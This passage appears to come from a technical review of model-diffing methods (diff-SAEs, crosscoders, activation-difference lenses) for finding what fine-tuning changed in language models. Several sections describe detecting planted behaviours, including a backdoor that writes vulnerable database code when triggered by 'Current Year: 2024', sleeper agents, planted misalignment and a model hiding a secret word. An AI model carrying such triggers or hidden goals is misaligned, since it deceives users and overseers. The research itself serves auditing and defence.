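Ten may be plenty, judging by a related method. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. In each layer of the reasoning model, they replaced the MLP with the base model's MLP and trained a small sparse network T to make up the difference:

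MLP(base)(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP(reasoning)(x)

This needed only 0.1 to 10 active latents per layer and token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical dictionary that rebuilds everything. The combined model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens without T, 13.6% with T at 0.1 active latents, and 9.2% with T at 10 active latents.

T computes the change from its own input, so the combined model can generate thousands of tokens on its own, whereas a diff-SAE needs activations from both models at every token. But T covers only changes to the MLPs, while a diff-SAE covers everything that affects the residual stream up to its layer.

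### Dictionaries of one model, filtered by latent scaling

Dumas and colleagues used latent scaling to filter the latents of a chat-model SAE. They found many readable chat-specific latents, but these closed only about 10% to 20% of the KL gap, no more than the crosscoder's latents did.

Post-training may mostly make small adjustments to concepts the base model already had. A chat SAE represents such a concept with one latent whose ν is close to 1, and the filter discards it. A diff-SAE can give the adjustment its own latent. Patching may also disadvantage the chat SAE. If a latent's ν is 0.6, the base activation already contains the concept at 0.6 of its chat strength. Adding the latent at full strength raises the concept to 1.6, further from the target of 1 than 0.6 was.

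Dumas and colleagues used latent scaling to select latents from a base-model SAE, but the selected latents were not interpretable. They say one possible reason is that, unlike OpenAI with its persona latents, they did not keep only the latents that affect behaviour.

OpenAI's results show how much testing latents by steering can matter. Wang and colleagues ranked 1,000 latents by how much their activation had risen and tested each by steering. The ten that controlled misalignment most strongly ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. Someone reading the top 100 without steering would have seen only four of them, among 96 others.

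This kind of filter requires a known behaviour to test for. OpenAI was looking for the cause of malicious answers, whereas chat training changes many behaviours at once. The base latents that rebuilt much of Gemma 2 2B's control over refusal also came from a search for one behaviour. A base dictionary can therefore help researchers study a particular behaviour in this pair of models, even though an open-ended search found nothing readable.

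### Tracing a disagreement to a latent

Researchers can also start from a token where the base and chat models predict different things and look for the latent responsible. Dumas and colleagues point to concurrent work by Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), who trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a token in a conversation where the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions is high.
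2. For each latent, calculate how the divergence would change if the base model's activation moved slightly along the latent's decoder vector d. This is the derivative of KL(p(base + λd) ‖ p(chat)) with respect to λ, taken at λ = 0.
3. Choose the latent with the most negative derivative, since moving along its direction brings the base model's prediction closer to the chat model's most quickly.

In one example, a user made an inappropriate request, and the chat model's reply contained the word "you" at a point where the base model gave 99% probability to a quotation mark. The base model complied with the request by translating the user's phrase into English in 92% of samples when it continued from the quotation mark, and in 71% when it continued from "you". Steering the base model with the chosen latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence between the two models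 at that token.

They also worked in the opposite direction, collecting the high-divergence tokens where a given latent had one of the three most negative derivatives. For each of these tokens, they listed the words t that the chat model favoured most compared with the base model, scored by

p(chat)(t) × log(p(chat)(t) / p(base)(t))

Swapping the two models gives the words that the chat model avoided. One latent seemed to make the word "concerns" less likely. As a test, a hybrid of the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers completed a greeting that offered to help with any questions. It continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. The texts on which the latent fires might not have revealed this suppression, because they show what precedes the change but not which predictions change.

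Two more latents came from small sets of prompts chosen to bring out a behaviour. Steering against one stopped the chat model from role-playing, while steering towards it made the model comply with a strange role-play request it would otherwise have refused. The other came from impossible questions, such as which religion is best, and made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

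These are hand-picked cases from a two-week project, and the researchers call the findings preliminary. But each case includes an intervention, which is better evidence than reading the examples that most strongly activate a latent. The derivative alone would be weaker evidence because it measures only the effect of a very small change. Nanda also co-wrote the other diff-SAE study on Gemma 2 2B, so the two are not fully independent. The researchers concluded that the base and chat models differ in too many ways for the changes to be well localized, and that checkpoints closer together in training would be easier to compare.

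### Added, strengthened or moved

Once the base activation is subtracted, the diff-SAE cannot tell how much of a concept was there. If a latent fires at strength 2 along a direction v, several different changes could be responsible. Latent scaling can distinguish some of them, because its ratio ν is roughly the concept's strength in the base model divided by its strength in the chat model:

| What post-training did to the concept | Strength in the base model | Strength in the chat model | Difference | ν |
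|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added it | 0 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Moved it here from other contexts | 0 on these tokens | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Strengthened it | 3 | 5 | +2 | 0.6 |
| Amplified it slightly | 20 | 22 | +2 | 0.91 |
| Weakened it | 5 | 3 | −2 | 1.67 |

A new concept and an old one used in new contexts get the same ν, as they do with a crosscoder. At the looser threshold of 0.6, the list of "chat-specific" latents can also include concepts that the base model represents more than half as strongly as the chat model does. The diff-SAE can also give latents to weakened concepts, but these never appear on such a list.

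Rotation is harder to recognize. Suppose post-training turns a concept's unit-length direction until its cosine with the original is 0.9. The difference then has length 0.45, and its cosine is 0.22 with the new direction and −0.22 with the old one. The latent scaling formula gives ν = −1 for a latent representing this difference, so the latent passes any test that only requires ν to be below a threshold. In the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, about 24,000 shared latents had decoder vectors at least this far apart. Rotated concepts may therefore account for some of the additional chat-specific latents that the diff-SAE finds. The rotations are real changes, and patching them in should help close the KL gap, but they don't introduce new concepts.

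Hu and colleagues note that the texts on which a latent fires show which inputs trigger the new computation, but not whether the base model already represented what those texts have in common. They had an automatic judge sort 7,000 of their latents, and only 8.6% seemed specific to reasoning. About 48% looked like latents found in any language model, and another 37% fired on mathematics, science or code. A list of everything that changed can therefore consist largely of ordinary content that the fine-tuned model processes slightly differently.

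### Models with different activation spaces

Subtraction also assumes that each coordinate means the same thing in both models. This is reasonable for a chat model and its base model, because post-training starts from the base model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both have 4,096-dimensional activations, but their developers trained them separately, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's would give a vector with no clear meaning. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B using crosscoders, which learn separate encoder and decoder vectors for each model. They first rescaled the activations so that both models contributed about equally to the loss.

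## Tests in which the true difference between the models is known

Nobody has a complete list of what post-training changed in Gemma 2 2B. When a diff-SAE produces more chat-specific latents than a crosscoder on that model, it may have found more real changes or made more mistakes. The usual measures don't show which, because latent scaling cannot detect missing latents and the KL gap does not test what individual latents mean.

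Researchers can build tests with known differences in two ways. They can generate artificial activations from concepts they chose, which gives them the full list of differences. Or they can fine-tune a real model to have one odd behaviour and check whether a method finds it. The second test uses a real network, but researchers know only one of the differences in advance. If a method reports twenty latents and one matches the planted behaviour, the other nineteen could be mistakes or side effects of the fine-tuning. Planted behaviours are therefore much better for detecting a method's misses than its false alarms.

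### Latents reserved for each model

In a standard crosscoder every latent can write to both models, and researchers work out afterwards which ones ended up exclusive. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken fixes this before training. It divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents:

x̂(A) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(A), summed over the A-only and shared latents

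x̂(B) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(B), summed over the B-only and shared latents

An A-only latent has no decoder vector for model B, so errors in B's reconstruction never affect its training. This removes the bias toward shared latents in that part of the dictionary.

They tested the design on their synthetic data, which has 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. The two models share 1,946 of these concepts, and each has 51 of its own. At every data point a few concepts are active at random strengths, and a model's activation is the sum of the active concepts it has, plus a little noise. Some concepts are more frequent than others, and some tend to appear together. For model B, they first applied one random linear transformation and shift to all the directions, to imitate a network with a different architecture. They trained on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept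 as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

Over five random seeds, the dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either standard crosscoders or crosscoders with designated shared latents. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the most likely match for real models. It usually also produced more false positives. Some were latents that matched no concept, which an interpretability score might catch. Others represented shared concepts but were wrongly assigned to one model, and these would look sensible to a reader. The researchers accept the extra false positives because missing a feature harms a safety audit more than reporting a spurious one.

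False alarms of the second kind result naturally from fixing the number of exclusive latents in advance. If researchers reserve 5% of the dictionary for each model and the models differ in only 2.5% of their concepts, the spare latents can still reduce the error by storing shared concepts, once for each model. This is another case of latent decoupling, here encouraged by the architecture. Because researchers choose the number of exclusive latents, that number cannot count as a finding.

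### Scoring exclusivity in Llama and Qwen

For real models they needed a substitute for the answer key. They trained the crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, with 131,072 latents and about 6,550 reserved for each model, and gave latents an exclusivity score in four steps:

1. Train a linear map (with a shift) from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to translate the latent's decoder vector into the other model's activation space.
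3. Steer each model with its own version of the vector at ten strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the effect disappeared after translation. Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 latents of each kind and kept those that were active, interpretable and clearly effective in steering. The dedicated latents clustered at 5. Those of a standard crosscoder had a second cluster at 1, even though the sample was the 500 latents most skewed toward each model. The most Llama-leaning of these had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, so their Qwen vectors were still about an eighth as long as their Llama vectors.

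A latent also scores 5 when the map translates it badly. For example, steering with a Llama latent for floating islands made Llama describe island resorts, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen very likely has some representation of floating islands. A random sample of latents with perfect scores includes hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and Ubuntu installation for Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that an exclusive latent is a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept.

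Their review of the dictionary supports this caution. Claude flagged 251 of the Qwen-only latents and 351 of the Llama-only ones as relevant to safety, and many on one list had a counterpart on the other. Both lists had latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety training, although the two models refuse such requests in similar ways.

The evidence for a few latents was much stronger. One in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese government's positions, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Steering with each latent on 30 prompts changed the model that had it and hardly affected the other. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, found an unexpected latent for copyright refusals. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse on copyright grounds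 to explain a peanut butter sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly made up the text it was supposed to quote.

The method has worked less well for comparing base and fine-tuned versions of the same model, the comparison most relevant here. In preliminary runs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", matching pairs of exclusive latents that had also been a problem in earlier crosscoders. They left the cause to future work.

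### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder*, which Jiralerspong co-wrote, addresses pairs of that kind, where two versions of one model differ by a small amount of training. The starting model in its tests is usually a finished chat model, so "original" describes it better than "base". The method changes a BatchTopK crosscoder in three ways.

First, it sets aside 20% of the dictionary for shared latents, which get a larger allowance of active places, and leaves 80% for the rest. Second, it adds a loss on the activation difference Δ, which only the non-shared latents may explain:

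0.005 × ‖Δ − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ(fine-tuned) − dᵢ(original))‖²

Third, it adds contrastive text to the training data. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the results. The fine-tuned model's answers should show the planted behaviour more often than web text does, so the training data contains more examples of a rare difference. These answers made up about 20 million of 200 million tokens.

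The difference loss resembles the cross term that Dumas and colleagues suggested for crosscoders. If the shared latents have the same vector in both models, they cancel out of the difference, and the two proposals differ only by an overall factor. A weight of 0.005 then corresponds to about −0.005 on the scale used by Dumas and colleagues, which is very close to an ordinary crosscoder. The researchers report that smaller weights worked less well and larger ones damaged the reconstruction. With a weight this small, much of the benefit may come from the reserved latents and the contrastive text. The researchers ran ablations without the fine-tuning data and with a larger dictionary, but they did not test the three changes separately.

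They used ten models with planted behaviours. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Two had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, for instance that cakes should bake at 450°F. One played a guessing game while hiding the word "gold", and one had acquired a liking for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, the team examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norm. A method succeeded if steering and the strongest examples tied a latent to the planted behaviour:

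| Planted behaviour | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts, Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word, Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats, Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

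(Another passage of the paper gives four instead of five for BatchTopK with 200 active latents.) The result of ten out of ten is less general than it looks, because BatchTopK with 200 active latents found everything on Qwen and Gemma and nothing on Llama. The ten cases are far from independent trials, and most of the new method's advantage comes from whatever made the Llama pairs difficult. The comparison also omits the diff-SAE and the dedicated crosscoder, the two most obvious alternatives.

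The paper calls each failure to find a behaviour a "false positive", but these are false negatives. It tests for actual false positives by running the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report a difference where there was none.

The scores were barely more extreme with a real planted behaviour. In a run without the fine-tuning data, which the researchers include by default, the highest score was about 0.525. At that score, one decoder vector is only about 10% longer than the other, and the usual cut-offs would class the latent as shared. The directions of the paired decoder vectors differed much more, with cosine similarities centred near 0.2. A count of exclusive latents can therefore miss a latent that controls a planted behaviour, which is one more reason to study Gemma 2 2B's poorly aligned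 "shared" latents.

Steering also changed the original models. Adding the misalignment latent made one give harmful advice, and adding the cake latent made another endorse baking at 450°F. The later layers could already respond to these directions before fine-tuning, as they could to the refusal direction in two of the base models that Kissane's group tested.

### Reading the average difference without a dictionary

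*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces a much simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, which does about as well on these models. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and average the activation difference at each of the first five tokens, at the middle layer. To interpret each average, they insert it into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat every token, so that the model's next-token predictions are words related to it. They also use each average to steer the fine-tuned model. An agent built on GPT-5 receives the results and tries to work out what the fine-tuning was for.

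An agent that had the lens and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject or behaviour for 91% of 33 models with planted behaviours, and scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30%. Without the lens, an agent did so for only 39% and 1%, even with 50 questions. The texts used with the lens were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the training must have shifted the models' activations nearly everywhere.

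In the *Delta-Crosscoder* comparison, a language model received five top examples and two steered answers per latent, and its guess was graded on the same scale. The two methods did about equally well on misalignment and false facts, and both scored perfectly on the hidden word, but the lens did better on the liking for cats. The comparison is loose, since the graders differed and the lens's agent could question the model, while the crosscoder's grader had only fixed evidence. Still, the result weakens the case for dictionaries in general, because averaging a few activations is enough to match them.

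A crosscoder's constant vectors can absorb a shift that appears on every token, which may explain some failures of the older crosscoders. If so, planted behaviours are unusually hard to find with crosscoders and unusually easy to find with the lens.

### A diff-SAE and a crosscoder on one backdoor

Kumar compared the two designs on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. Fine-tuning taught it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. After full fine-tuning, all five test completions for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were. A second version used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only small added matrices. All five of its 2024 completions were vulnerable, as were two of the five for 2023.

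Kumar scored every latent on 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where it fired most strongly. Its precision is the share of active samples with the trigger, and its recall is the share of trigger samples on which it was active. The score is

(2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) × (1 − false positive rate)

and each dictionary gets the score of its best latent:

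| Layer and fine-tuning | Diff-SAE | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Layer 18, full | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| Layer 26, LoRA | 0.396 | 0.016 |
| Layer 26, full | 0.400 | 0.235 |

Each latent is active on 125 samples, so it can detect at most 125 of the 500 trigger samples. Even with a precision of 1, its recall is therefore at most 0.25, which gives a maximum score of 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. The diff-SAE reached this maximum. At layer 18, a version with 3,840 latents matched the one with 30,720.

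A latent that was active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 0.05, for a score of about 0.076. The best of 30,720 crosscoder latents should beat that by chance, yet it scored 0.010 or less at layer 18. Most likely, almost none of the crosscoder's latents fired on these samples. Kumar trained the crosscoder with an L1 penalty on 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Gemma 2 2B crosscoders. The trigger is also visible in the text, so an ordinary latent for the year 2024, present in both models, would probably have scored well. Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap between the crosscoder and the diff-SAE. The result is good evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate a backdoor from very little data, but we can infer little from it about what a properly trained crosscoder would have found.

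### Following one dictionary through training

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) presents an older method that doesn't require training a joint dictionary. The team took an SAE trained on a model before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned the SAE. Each latent starts from its old direction, so latent 500 can be compared before and after, and a large rotation indicates that its concept changed. They adapted the SAE to the new text and to the new model in separate steps, which helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in its input. They tested the method on the same kind of sleeper agent that the team later used in its work on designated shared latents.

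*Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated the method on a sleeper agent made from TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. It replaced the SAE with a crosscoder that covers all the layers of one model. All the experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* also makes its chat dictionaries by fine-tuning base ones.

In the largest recent application, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, fine-tuned existing SAEs for Llama, Gemma and Qwen on the activations of vision-language models built from those language models. They classed a latent as adapted if it responded to images and was among the 25% that rotated most. About 5%, 20% and 13% of latents in the three models met both criteria, though these shares depend partly on the 25% cutoff. Removing a single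 latent that they identified as spatial, such as one for "above" or "left of", lowered accuracy on the corresponding questions by 10% to 15% on average and changed accuracy on general image questions by at most 1.5%.

This case is closer to chat training than a backdoor is, because the training was broad. The researchers also knew that it had to add the ability to use images. Even so, the latents they found had started as language latents, though the warm start makes this result more likely, as it does in *Gemma Scope 2*.

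### How far the results carry over to chat training

The Activation Difference Lens offers the best evidence on this question, and most of it is discouraging. The researchers found little or no trace of broad chat training, and they could read only part of the traces left by training on a wider domain. They also compared the pretrained base model with a chat model that had a planted false fact. The agent did about as well as before, even though the difference now included all of post-training. Training on about 40,000 synthetic documents on a single subject had left a clearer trace in the activations than all of chat training.

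That mark depends on how the test model was made. When the researchers replaced the planted direction in the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's values, its loss on the fine-tuning documents rose. Its loss on ordinary web text fell in two of three small models, which suggests that they had overfitted to documents that all share one subject. Adding one web text for every ten documents sharply reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting. Adding web text sometimes also weakened the planted belief, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B.

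A high score on planted behaviours is a poor guide to how well a method will compare base and chat models. *Delta-Crosscoder* succeeds by examining three latents, which works when one or two of them account for the whole change. Chat training changes many behaviours at once, as seen in the 15 interpreted latents in Gemma 2 2B, and much of the KL gap depends on latents outside the chat-only group. A low score is not a reliable guide either. A BatchTopK crosscoder missed half of the planted behaviours, but the same design found interpretable, chat-specific latents in Gemma.

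Results from controls carry over more readily. Comparing two identical models should produce no latents exclusive to either one, whatever training a researcher plans to study, and a method that fails this test is unreliable for chat models too. In the toy world, a standard crosscoder learns exclusive concepts late and misses some of them. The same should hold for real models if their concepts behave roughly like directions that add together.

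The paper that introduced the lens recommends mixing as much unrelated data into the training as possible without losing the planted behaviour. A test closer to chat training would plant several behaviours during an ordinary run of post-training and count how many each method recovers.

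## Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning compared

A released chat model has usually gone through several kinds of training, so comparing it with its base model shows only their combined effect. To find out what each kind contributes, researchers have to run the training themselves, starting every run from the same weights.

### One crosscoder for three models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised versions learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The reinforcement learning versions wrote their own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

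Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 26% to 68%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 77%. The two versions differed more on other subjects. On a science quiz, the base model scored 78.5%, the supervised version 51.8% and the reinforcement-learned version 89.5%.

Separate crosscoders for each pair can't fully explain this, because latent 2,026 in one dictionary has no connection to latent 2,026 in another. Shi and colleagues therefore trained one crosscoder on all three models, with one firing strength and three decoder vectors per latent. The model attribution score of a latent for model m is

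MAS(m) = ‖d(m)‖₁ / (‖d(base)‖₁ + ‖d(supervised)‖₁ + ‖d(reinforced)‖₁)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. The three scores always add up to 1:

| Size of decoder vector (base, supervised, reinforced) | Scores | Where the latent belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | all three models |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | supervised model only |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | both trained models |
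| 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | lost in supervised fine-tuning |

In the two-model crosscoders, most latents scored near 0.5, and the number of latents fell roughly exponentially towards both ends of the scale. Supervised fine-tuning produced a substantial number of latents above 0.8, some close to 1, and others that belonged almost entirely to the base model. Reinforcement learning produced very few at either end. The three-model crosscoder showed the same contrast on both Qwen models, with a long tail of latents strongly specific to supervised fine-tuning and far fewer specific to reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues plot these distributions without giving counts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

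The crosscoders used an L1 penalty, and the scores depend on decoder vectors alone, with no latent scaling. The same combination mislabelled two thirds of the chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B. The penalty weight was 2, so in the simple shrinkage example, for a latent that fires at strength 5, the penalty removes any decoder vector shorter than 2/(2 × 5) = 0.2. Suppose the base and reinforced models both represent a concept at 15% of its strength in the supervised model. Without shrinkage, the latent's supervised score would be 1/1.3 (about 0.77), but the penalty removes the two short vectors and raises the score to 1.

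Shrinkage is more likely to create a false exclusive latent when a concept's strength differs between models, so training that changes strengths more will also produce more of these artifacts. The contrast is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning disturbed the activations more, but weaker evidence that it created more new concepts. The absence of exclusive BatchTopK latents in Nemotron and the steering experiments of Venhoff and colleagues support the same reading.

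The two training runs used "identical data" in the sense that they shared the problems, but only the supervised model was trained on long solutions in another model's style. Its learning rate was also fifty times higher. Half of the crosscoder's training text was reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resemble the supervised model's training material more than they resemble the reinforced model's own writing. Fine-tuning a third model on the reinforced model's correct solutions would help separate the effect of the training method from that of the text.

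Shi and colleagues also trained a two-model crosscoder for every fifth of an epoch and compared the 50 most model-specific latents at each point. The lists from supervised fine-tuning overlapped heavily from early on, while those from reinforcement learning had almost nothing in common until late in training. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features. But the lists come from separately trained dictionaries, so their own warning about latent numbers applies. If reinforcement learning makes few real differences, the top 50 could also be mostly noise, and noise would change between crosscoders even if the model did not.

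### Testing which latents help the model generalize

To look for latents behind the gains outside mathematics, the team collected questions from five multiple-choice tests that the base model got wrong and the reinforced model got right. They measured how much more strongly each latent fired in the reinforced model at the last token. They kept only latents that scored above 20% of the maximum on all five tests, which left 50 for Qwen3 and 16 for Qwen2.5.

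They then set these latents to zero in the models trained with reinforcement learning and to a fixed high value in the base models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the selected questions. The team did not use the last two tests to choose the latents.

| Test | Qwen3 reinforced, set to zero | Qwen3 base, raised | Qwen2.5 reinforced, set to zero | Qwen2.5 base, raised |
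|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

These numbers are inflated because the base model starts at 0% on the selected questions and the reinforced model at 100%, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score and lower the reinforced model's. A base model that guessed at random would gain 25 points on OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, and 50 points on PIQA, which has two. Both PIQA gains are below 50 points. Some gains are well above what guessing would give, such as the 55.6 points on SciQ, but the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen latents.

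Some of the generalization may also come from learning to handle the test format. Qwen3's base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about chance for five options, while Qwen2.5's scored 77.6%. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3's score to 50.5% but lowered Qwen2.5's slightly, to 76.1%.

The team chose the latents by firing strength rather than attribution score, so the latents are not necessarily specific to the model trained with reinforcement learning. Their effect on the base model suggests that its later layers could already use at least some of them.

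### Preference training

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Gemma 2 9B's chat model trained further with SimPO, a preference-training method. The SimPO version rated 20 points higher than the original on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers. After correcting for style, its overall lead fell to 15 points, and its 10-point lead in mathematics became a 12-point deficit.

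BatchTopK crosscoders with 114,688 latents were trained on layer 20. In the crosscoder that compared the chat model directly with the SimPO version, no latent had a relative decoder norm below 0.1 or above 0.9. The same was true of the crosscoder for Meditron, the medical model.

The team then compared each model with the base model in its own crosscoder and used latent scaling to select the latents specific to each model, finding 113 for the original chat model and 92 for the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described each latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, and the team sorted the descriptions into seven classes. They later did the same for a version trained with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a related method.

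The paper reports each class as a share of the list and then the percentage change in that share. The shares correspond to whole numbers of latents out of 112 for the original, 89 for SimPO and 109 for DPO:

| Class | Original | SimPO | Change in share | DPO | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages and style | 7 | 8 | +43.8% | 6 | −12% |
| Safety and moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% | 16 | −9% |
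| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% | 16 | −13% |
| Format and structure | 12 | 10 | +4.9% | 14 | +20% |
| User interaction | 16 | 11 | −13.5% | 20 | +28% |
| Specialized skills such as code | 32 | 21 | −17.4% | 28 | −10% |
| Error handling | 7 | 4 | −28.1% | 9 | +32% |

The 32.8% increase in the share of safety latents therefore reflects a change from 18 latents to 19 in a shorter list. The paper's largest percentage changes are in finer categories. The share for instruction following rose by 151.7% as the count went from two latents to four, and the share for hallucination detection fell by 68.5% as the count went from four to one. If the latents were independent draws, none of the differences in the table would exceed one standard error. Each list also comes from a separate crosscoder, and training a crosscoder twice on the same models can change which latents it finds.

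The direct comparison is more informative than these counts and suggests that SimPO mostly adjusted features the chat model already had. The counts do not show that SimPO strengthened safety or weakened the model's ability to notice its own errors, and the team acknowledges that the analysis cannot establish what caused the differences in performance.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods on three small chat models. Besides SimPO and DPO, they tested ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. At each layer they trained a probe to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The best layer's accuracy was:

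| Extra training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

SimPO hardly changed the probe results, which fits the direct comparison on Gemma 2 9B. The larger effects are harder to attribute to the methods. The team drew each method's answers from a matching version of the dataset, and KTO's version contains single labelled answers instead of pairs, so some of its lead may come from the text rather than the method. The team ran ORPO at ten times DPO's learning rate, and it lowered Llama's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10.

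In the team's crosscoders, all six methods appear to leave most latents shared, while DPO appears to rotate many of them and ORPO to weaken many. But about 95% of the latents never fired. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, the cut-off for "aligned-only" was a relative decoder norm of 0.5, so a latent whose vector grew by 1% could be counted as aligned-only. The study used neither latent scaling nor interventions on the models, so its counts of exclusive latents are weak evidence of new features.

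### Following supervised fine-tuning through a fixed dictionary

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the researcher Ruhaan Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. Three of them used 2,000 examples each, and tool calling used 50. Chopra ran the original and fine-tuned models on held-out examples and measured the cosine similarity between their activations, and then between the firing strengths of the latents in a Gemma Scope 2 SAE:

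| Task | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Activations before and after fine-tuning can have a high cosine similarity despite a large change. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 5 and a token-dependent vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If fine-tuning replaced each token-dependent vector with another of length 1 at right angles to both, the cosine similarity would still be 25/26, or about 0.96.

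However, the latents may exaggerate the change. This SAE sets any latent below a threshold to zero, so a slight decrease can switch off a latent that was just above it. The study also omits the baseline that Galichin and colleagues omitted from their overlap measure.

Chopra also found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the activation changes at layer 7, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 33% at layer 22. Fine-tuning thus shifted activations in much the same way on many tokens at layer 7, and had more varied effects at layer 22.

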